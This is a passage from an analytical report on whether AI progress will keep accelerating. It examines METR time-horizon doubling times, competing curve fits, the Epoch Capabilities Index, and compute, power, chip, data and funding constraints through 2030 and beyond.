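The people METR times also start without any knowledge of the project. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, and someone who already knows the code may be much faster. Lewis (2026) reports in *General capability* that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as contractors on maintenance tasks from METR's own software. A 40-hour time horizon might therefore correspond to only half a day's work for an experienced team member.

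The figures also apply mainly to software. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differed widely. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

### From seven months to less than four

METR first estimated in March 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It revised its tasks and re-estimated the trend in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*. Its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months. A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year.

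| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 7 times |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

These rates lead to different forecasts. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A working year of 2,000 hours is 5.6 doublings from a 40-hour week. Those doublings would take a little over three years at the March 2025 rate and about 20 months at the November 2026 rate.

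Part of the change in January came from the new set of tasks. METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. On the new set, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, so growth had sped up on both sets, but by less on the old one.

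The November doubling time, about 110 days, is within the range METR gave in January for models since 2023, so it does not show a further speed-up. But it does count against an early slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets and they could no longer expand it so quickly. Growth had not slowed by November 2026.

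### How much the figures can bear

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the current rate. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks and the model passed most of the tasks it was given, so there were too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. The human times for long tasks are also less certain. Of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and had estimated the times for the rest.

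In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on information from Anthropic, the model's developer.

The November update addresses this by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. Models can fail at the longer tasks, so the fitted curve can cross 50% within the range of tasks METR has run. This reduces the error from extrapolation, but the lengths of these tasks are estimates, which increases the error in measuring task length. In the update, the models also did worse on tasks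 that depended on judgement.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the time horizons. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every time horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation, but an error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could lengthen or shorten the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, lengthened the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

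The estimated doubling time itself could be too long if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. Their faster times would make those tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, so growth would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

METR's method of fitting a curve can also give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. Lewis discusses an exercise in which someone changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every short task it had failed. Its time horizon fell by about 25%, because the better results on short tasks made the fitted curve steeper, and the curve then fell to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

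Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined the assumption behind the curve that every tenfold increase in a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. He fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

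GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in February 2025, so the best models crossed this easy stretch in between. Some of the fast growth in those two years may therefore have little to do with faster progress in AI. But growth did not slow after that. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, the time horizon rose twelvefold, doubling every 3.2 months. Even if the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was 4.7 months, still much shorter than seven months.

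### The S-curves of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), by three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, challenges METR's chart. The researchers fitted a logistic curve over time to METR's own figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR had said the inflection point of such a curve would be far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found one at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper. On their curve, the time horizon was therefore already growing by fewer minutes each month when the paper came out.

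METR does not use a logistic curve because it sees no sign of a slowdown, and without a slowdown, any estimate of the curve's upper limit is little more than a guess.

#### Minutes or logarithms

The two groups reached different results largely because they measured error differently. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, so it counts errors as ratios. Ge and colleagues fit their logistic curve to the time horizon itself, so they count errors in minutes.

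Suppose that a curve gives 163 minutes for a model measured at 173, and 15 minutes for a model measured at 5. Both errors are 10 minutes, so they count equally when the fit uses minutes. But the first is an error of 6%, while the second is too high by a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, the squared errors are

(ln(173/163))² ≈ 0.0035 and (ln 3)² ≈ 1.21

and the second counts about 340 times as much.

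A curve fitted to time horizons in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the few models with the longest horizons. Their horizons rose in roughly a straight line during 2025, which looks like the middle of an S-curve. A curve fitted to the logarithms gives every doubling since 2019 the same weight, so several years of steady doublings can hide a recent slowdown. Logarithms still suit these data better, because METR's uncertainty grows with the time horizon. On METR's original tasks, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so a 10-minute error for that model should count for less than a 10-minute error for GPT-4.

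The logistic curve fits much better when errors are measured in minutes, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But METR did not choose its curve to minimise that error, and the logistic curve has an extra adjustable parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

Doubling times also test the logistic curve. The curve's percentage growth rate falls from the start and reaches half its early value at the inflection point. The doubling time should therefore have been twice its early length by June 2025 and kept getting longer, but METR's estimates show it getting shorter.

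#### Two technologies multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also give a reason to expect a plateau. They split a model's ability into a base part, from training on text, and a reasoning part, from training the model to work through problems in steps. Each part follows its own logistic curve over time, and the two multiply:

h = γ1·b·(1 + γ2·r)

Here b is the base part, r is the reasoning part, which is zero for models without reasoning training, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. In the fit, the base part passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to pass its own in June 2026. On this account, reasoning training arrived just as the gains from ordinary training were shrinking, which made two S-curves look like one exponential.

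Their theorem concerns a simpler version with any number of technologies, whose inflection points are evenly spaced. In this version, the product grows exponentially before the first inflection point, grows more and more slowly between the first and the last, and stays nearly flat afterwards. This happens because growth factors multiply. If three technologies each improve ability by a factor of 1.5 a year, their combined factor is about 3.4. It falls to 2.25 when one levels off, to 1.5 when the second does, and to 1, meaning no growth, when the third does.

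The theorem can't be used to predict when the plateau will come, because that depends on how many technologies there are and when each one levels off. A new technology adds another factor and postpones the plateau. Kurzweil also described a succession of S-curves, and he expected the next technology to arrive in time. Ge and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees this.

The simple version also has a growth rate that can only fall, so it cannot explain why METR's doubling time got shorter after 2023. The version fitted to the data can explain this because it adds reasoning partway through.

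#### The ceilings their curves imply

Ge and colleagues give dates for their inflection points but no ceilings. The ceilings below are rough calculations from their dates and METR's figures.

On the tasks METR used at the time, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had 109 minutes in July, so the single curve must have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June. Its ceiling is twice that, about 200 minutes.

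The product of two curves allows more growth and stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. If that exponential passes near GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025 and doubles about every six and a half months, it reaches roughly 6.4 hours by July. By then the reasoning curve is about halfway to its ceiling and the base curve has nearly levelled off, so the time horizon can at most about double again, to around 13 hours.

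Recent models got higher figures on METR's January tasks than on its old tasks. The largest increase for any model was 55%, and raising both ceilings by that much makes them about 5 and 20 hours.

One model had already passed the lower ceiling before the paper came out. In December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the old tasks, though with a very wide interval. In February it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the bottom of that interval is slightly above 5 hours. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, a working week, is about twice the higher ceiling. Astra was measured on another set of tasks, so that comparison is looser, but the gap is large. Astra's estimate also exceeds the 24 hours that Cotra first forecast for the end of 2026.

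So both fitted curves were wrong about 2026. Ge and colleagues did not present them as firm forecasts, and they said that new data should decide between the two accounts. They are still right that the data cannot exclude a plateau. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 400 or 4,000 hours would fit the past data about as well as an exponential. But someone who raises the ceiling each time a model passes it is no longer learning anything from the chart. Their better argument is that if growth so far came from two technologies, further growth depends on how much more growth those two can produce and on whether a third arrives.

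### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's chart relies on one collection of tasks, whereas Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks so that researchers can compare models that were never tested on the same ones. Epoch AI notes that a single benchmark usually saturates within one to three years, and each new benchmark has its own scale. The index links these scales using models tested on more than one benchmark. According to Lewis, it draws on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks.

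The method resembles the one behind many intelligence tests. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. On a benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.2, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88%, and one at 170 should score 98%. The two ten-point gains are equal on the index, but the second adds far less to the score because the benchmark is nearly saturated.

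The scale has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 therefore does not mean that a model is 15% better than one that scores 130, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C.

Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen linearly by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The series began with OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6. At 14 points a year, the top score would reach about 165 after two years, and GPT-6 Astra, released almost exactly two years later, scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By this measure, progress had not slowed as of September 2026.

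The overall score hides differences between subjects. Lee gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The scores are also uncertain. Claude Fable 5, the leader in June, had 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166, a range equal to about half a year of progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch AI adopted a new statistical model in 2026 to estimate such uncertainty better. It also warns that developers can tune their models to particular benchmarks, which makes some scores too high.

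#### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Like METR's chart, the index seems to show a speed-up around 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a speed-up in four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months.

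Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Their results were best fit by one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no change. This may be because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training, but there were also few early results to compare with. The other three mostly test mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

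The study is good evidence about whether growth got faster. But none of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, so the study did not compare continued growth with an approaching plateau.

Lewis suspects that even the speed-up may come partly from the tests. Benchmarks released since 2024 mostly cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the areas where reasoning models are strongest. They also separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. METR's tasks also change in kind as they get longer. The shortest quarter are mostly single software steps, while the longer ones need many steps in a row, so a small improvement at each step makes a large difference to the result. Progress on METR's chart speeds up at about the point where models move from the single-step tasks to the longer ones.

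If Lewis is right, the two charts are not independent evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024, because both may have been distorted in the same way. Such a distortion could plausibly explain the bend in the trend, but it cannot explain why the best models have kept improving quickly on the longer tasks since then.

### Why a straight line and an exponential can agree

METR's time horizon curves steeply upwards, while Epoch AI's index rises in a straight line. The charts look like evidence for different views, but they mostly agree. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If the index E rises 14 points a year from a starting value E0, then

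E = E0 + 14t

h = h0·2^((E − E0)/5) = h0·2^(2.8t)

The time horizon then grows about sevenfold a year, doubling every 4.3 months, which is close to what METR measured. Lewis also got a nearly straight line from METR's results alone by plotting the percentage of METR's tasks that each model completed. Each extra 6 percentage points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

To tell whether ability is growing exponentially or in a straight line, we need a scale on which each step is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. The equal steps of Epoch AI's index come from the formula that turns capability into scores, and another formula might fit the data equally well but space the models differently.

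Hours have a natural zero and a practical meaning, but they give strange results as a measure of ability. Lewis puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. If ability is proportional to time horizon, the 426-minute gain between them was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Claude Opus 4.5. On Epoch AI's index, the same step is 5 points, or about four months of ordinary progress.

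Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in AI's time horizon may come from how long tasks take people rather than from how AI improves. The time a person needs may rise exponentially as a task gets harder. A child can work out an entry in the multiplication table in seconds, but might need years of study before attempting a question from a doctoral exam. We would not usually say that the doctoral student is millions of times better at mathematics. If human time does rise this way, steady gains in AI ability would produce an exponentially growing time horizon.

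The exponential would still matter in that case. Employers pay for hours of work, so a model that can take on a month-long project is far more useful to them than one limited to a day's work, even if the difference in ability is small. Hours may be the better unit for forecasts about jobs or research, but neither scale is reliable for judging how much more intelligent one model is than another.

The choice of scale also affects what counts as levelling off. Suppose the index slowed from 14 points a year to 5. Many people would call that drop of nearly two-thirds a plateau. But if 5 points still corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the time horizon would keep doubling every year, which is exponential growth.

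Some findings, such as the date a model first completes a particular month-long project, do not depend on the scale used to measure ability. If new models could do nothing that older ones could not, that plateau would also appear on every chart where scores were still below the maximum. The best models kept completing longer tasks in software and mathematics through November 2026, so they had not reached such a plateau in those fields.

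## Whether chips, power, data and money can keep growing

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by about 600. People who forecast continued exponential progress mostly assume that compute will keep growing at roughly this rate, while those who expect a plateau often foresee a shortage of chips, electricity, text or money.

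### Where the growth comes from

The compute in a training run depends on how many chips a developer uses, how fast each one works and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI estimated how quickly each of these factors has grown since 2018.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 times | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |

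Multiplying these gives growth of 3.6 times a year, a little below the 4.2 times that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period. The figures differ because many developers publish only some of the data.

Spending is not a fourth source, since it pays for the chips and the hours they run. But it is useful to know how much of the growth is simply money. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5 times a year, while the performance a dollar buys has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023. The periods differ, but the product is close to the total:

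3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth comes from spending more and one-quarter from better value for money.

Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth in training compute to end. After about nine months, waiting for newer chips and methods is better than continuing to train with old ones. Epoch AI expects leading runs to reach that length around 2027. Unless developers compensate by using more chips, growth in training compute would then slow from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

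### Moore's law and specialised chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used proportionally less power. The power savings largely ended in the mid-2000s, so clock speeds stopped rising. Transistors have kept shrinking, but more slowly, and each generation of chip factories costs more than the last.

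AI chips have improved quickly, partly because they are specialised. An ordinary processor has to be good at many kinds of work, including long chains of steps that each depend on the one before. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and a chip can do thousands of the individual multiplications at once. CSET's *AI Chips* explains that specialised chips are fast and efficient at AI calculations because their designers accept poor performance on other work.

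Developers also found that neural networks work well with less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI has gone from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and going all the way to 4 makes chips about eight times faster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* points out that this gain cannot be repeated, because there is little or no room left to cut bits.

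Nvidia's leading chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the newer one, the H100, did 17 times as much computation per dollar, an improvement of 1.6 times a year. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has grown more slowly on average, doubling about every two and a half years, or 1.3 times a year. The slower rate may be the safer guide now that lowering numerical precision further can add little more.

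Physics may become a serious limit in the 2040s. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that current silicon chip technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as it was then. According to Epoch AI, computation per watt doubles about every 2.7 years, and at that rate chips would reach the limit in about two decades. This hardly affects forecasts for 2030. It matters more if matching a brain takes 10²¹ operations a second, because that much computation would take about 34 years to become cheap at the long-run rate of improvement, and the last part of that improvement would probably require a new kind of hardware.

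### What more compute buys

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from the resources used to train it. The simple version that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 treats all error as avoidable. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind improved on it in 2022, in a paper about a model called Chinchilla:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

L is the error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of pieces of text it trains on. Even a perfect model would have an error of 1.69, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. The other two terms are avoidable error. Developers get the most from their compute by raising N and D together, with about 20 pieces of text for each adjustable number. Since training takes about 6·N·D operations, making both ten times larger requires a hundred times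 the compute.

The table starts with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion adjustable numbers and trained on 1.4 trillion pieces of text. The last column converts the error into the probability that a model typically gives to the piece of text that came next.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Avoidable error | Probability given to the right piece |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 14.4% |
| 100 | 0.124 | 16.3% |
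| 10,000 | 0.062 | 17.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | 17.9% |

Each hundredfold increase in compute halves the avoidable error. (Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the constants in 2024, which changes the numbers somewhat but not the pattern.)

People who expect a plateau focus on the price. At recent rates, a hundredfold increase in computing takes 2.9 years and multiplies the cost of a run by about 36. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of a leading run at about $500 million. The next halving of the error would cost about $18 billion and the one after that about $650 billion, each for a gain of a percentage point or less in the last column.

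People who expect growth to continue need to know how much more a model can do with the extra compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two older families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The training method is nearly constant within a family, so differences in ability come mainly from compute. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, each tenfold increase multiplied the time horizon by roughly the same factor. The gains shrank slightly for the largest models, though less so once the researchers adjusted for the largest Llama models being trained on too little text for their size. The researchers don't consider the evidence decisive, because it comes from only two families and the gains shrank somewhat at the top.

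If the pattern holds, both sides are right about the scaling law. Multiplying compute by a constant factor multiplies task length by a constant factor, so task length grows exponentially for as long as compute does. When compute growth slows, growth in task length and everything else that depends on compute slows too.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the most detailed study of how long compute can keep growing. It concluded that developers could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. That would continue the fourfold annual growth seen at the time. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each limit would allow, counting chips by how many H100s would do the same work.

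| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Text, images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion pieces | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays in signals between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

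Grok 4, released in July 2025, had the largest known training run so far, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. That exceeded the forecast, which implied about 2 × 10²⁶ by then. But the same trend would reach about 1.3 × 10²⁷ by December 2026, and no developer has disclosed a run that large.

One likely reason is secrecy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024. Developers have also moved compute from the final training run to the experiments before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was trained on more text than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. According to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, several times the price of one leading run. The size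 of the largest run is therefore a worse guide to a developer's total effort than it was in 2024. If Grok 4 still holds the record at the end of 2026, the largest run would have to grow 4.5-fold each year to reach the forecast by the end of 2030.

### Electricity

Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first thing to limit the size of training runs. It started from Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,000 chips that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI assumed that chips would become four times as efficient by 2030, that lower precision would double that efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so the larger run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

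The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the difficulty is getting 6 gigawatts to one developer in time. New transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants had recently waited an average of five years to connect to the grid. Developers can avoid some of this delay by building gas plants next to their data centres, which takes less than two years. Epoch AI calculated that this would add about 20% to the cost of the chips, rising to 40% by 2030 as chips get cheaper, so a company that can afford the chips can also afford the power.

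Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A training run of the forecast size needs almost 20 million, which would take another 3.7 doublings. If the trend continues, one site could have enough by early 2029.

There are already signs that the largest data centres may not keep growing this fast. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, but if the record kept doubling every seven months, it would be about 6 million by then. Bigger sites take longer to build. The first Colossus took 122 days, while a one-gigawatt site takes about two years. A developer therefore has to order its next data centre before finding out whether the last one was worth the money. However, developers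 could train one model across several sites, as Google reportedly did with Gemini Ultra, and Epoch AI thought the connections between sites would be easier to provide than the electricity.

### Chip manufacturing

TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the fast memory that holds the network's numbers next to the processor, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers can expand. In 2024 Epoch AI identified the memory and the "packaging" that joins it to the processor as the two bottlenecks. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that both were still the bottlenecks in 2025.

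The chip supply has still grown fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

For the 2024 forecast to hold, the world would need about 100 million H100 equivalents by 2030, so that one developer could have a fifth of them. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million, two-thirds of them that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold each year, the total will pass 100 million during 2027, well before 2030.

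The leading developers, however, have been increasing their compute faster than the supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of it. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the chip industry. Their customers also compete with their researchers for chips, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026.

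### Text and practice

Epoch AI estimated that the searchable web contains about 500 trillion pieces of text, compared with 15 trillion in the largest known training sets of 2024. By the Chinchilla rule, 500 trillion pieces is enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ operations. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 800 trillion, more than the whole searchable web had in 2024.

Much of the web is also too poor in quality to train on. FineWeb, a widely used collection, contains only about 15% of the raw text it was drawn from. The same share of the whole web would be 75 trillion pieces, enough for a run only about three times the size of Grok 4's. Developers can train on the same text several times, but with diminishing benefit. Images and video might triple the supply, although nobody knows how much they help a model to reason. This is why Epoch AI's range for data is so much wider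 than its ranges for power and chips.

Developers can also have models produce their own training data. A model writes many solutions to a programming problem, a program tests them, and the developer keeps the ones that work. This helps because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. In reinforcement learning, the developer also adjusts the model after its attempts so that whatever succeeded becomes more likely. The main limits on how much a model can practice are then compute and the number of tasks with a reliable check. Genewein and colleagues think this kind of practice may get developers past the shortage of text fairly smoothly.

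Epoch AI roughly estimated that generating good enough training text would take about as much compute as training on it, doubling the total. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games, DeepMind used about 100 times as much compute to play practice games as to train the network. A model that learns from its own output can also get worse if that output is poorly checked, a problem called model collapse.

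*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay that argues for a plateau, points to signs that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already acquired from text. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning will run out too, once developers have drawn out those abilities. The new proofs in mathematics show either that models had acquired a great deal from text or that reinforcement learning can add something new. They don't show which, and the answer affects how long the gains can last.

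### Money

AI companies could pay for more compute out of their growing revenue. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, calculate that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Revenue that tripled every year would match the present world economy in about six years. You and Bye use this calculation to argue that revenue growth has to slow down within that time unless AI transforms the whole economy.

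The companies that build the data centres are closer to their financial limits. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and used up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits, according to Epoch AI. In June, it projected that the capital spending of five of these companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once that happens, they have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares.

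Anthropic's spending plans depend heavily on further growth. Its securities filing of 2 November 2026 disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*. Its revenue for the quarter was $17 billion. The commitments equal 13 years of revenue at that rate, or the next two and a half years of revenue if it triples every year. Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, which is faster than tripling every year but much slower than the 144% growth of the quarter before.

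Investors have become more doubtful. An index of chipmakers' shares fell by a quarter over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*. Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the sell-off of 5 November to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible political obstacles to new data centres. Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money, but they are weak evidence about how much compute will be available in the next year or two, because companies order chips and buildings long in advance. They would matter more for the data centres that developers hope to open in 2029.

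#### When one training run would cost 1% of world output

Suppose that the largest run cost $500 million at the start of 2026 and that the cost keeps growing 3.5 times a year. Suppose also that world output is $115 trillion and grows 5% a year in money terms. One per cent of it is $1,150 billion, so the cost reaches that share after t years, where

0.5 × 3.5^t = 1,150 × 1.05^t

t = ln(2,300)/ln(3.5/1.05) ≈ 6.4

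That is mid-2032. Less than two years later, a single run would cost 10% of world output, which is hardly possible unless AI has made the economy far larger.

The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If the largest run already cost $5 billion, which is within the range the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the next generation, the date would be mid-2030. If costs grow only 2.4-fold a year, their average since 2016 according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), it would be 2035. These costs cover only the final run's share of the hardware and energy. They leave out experiments, salaries and the cost of the data centre over the rest of its working life, so total spending would become a problem sooner.

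Money is thus the firmest of the four limits. Engineers can build more power stations and chip factories, and models can practise without new text, but spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. If spending stopped growing, better chips alone would increase the compute of each run by about 1.5 times a year, so a tenfold increase would take nearly six years instead of 17 months. There would be no sudden stop, as You points out in Epoch AI's newsletter, because data centres would keep adding chips and researchers would keep training new models on them.

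### How much a slowdown would delay AI

Whitfill and colleagues estimated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the time horizon h depends on training compute C and on the efficiency of the algorithms, A:

h = k·(A·C)^γ

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and these need compute as well. In the long run, A therefore grows at a fixed multiple m of the growth rate of compute. If g stands for a growth rate, then

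g_h = γ·(g_C + g_A) = γ·(1 + m)·g_C

Halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon, because it slows down training and research together.

They applied this to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its compute, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Under that projection, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that succeeds 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), was less pessimistic. It also forecast that limits on compute would slow the trend, but that more investment in algorithms would make up for part of the loss.

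Two of the model's assumptions are open to question. One is that more researchers, human or artificial, cannot make up for a shortage of compute. The other is that the time horizon keeps doubling every seven months. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, but the growth of compute has not sped up by as much. Something besides the amount of compute must have sped up the trend, so the time horizon depends less closely on compute than the model implies.

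The faster trend also changes the size of the delays. Suppose the time horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months. Suppose also that growth in compute drops from 5x to 1.5x a year in January 2028, and the doubling time then becomes about four times as long, as the model predicts.

| Length of task | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | April 2027 |
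| One working year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | May 2029 | mid-2033 |

A slowdown in 2028 would come too late to affect the month-long tasks, but it would delay the year-long ones by about 13 months and the longest by about four years. The delay to human-level AI therefore depends on how far AI still has to go when compute growth slows. If doing year-long tasks is enough to count as human level, the delay would be short. If human level requires much more than that, *Slowdown After 2028* may be right that progress that took about six years this decade would take 20 to 25 years starting in the next.

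## Whether better algorithms and AI-run research can keep progress going

If growth in compute slows, faster improvement in algorithms could make up for some of the loss. AI now does part of the research behind such improvements. But some of the gain from better algorithms may depend on more compute, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

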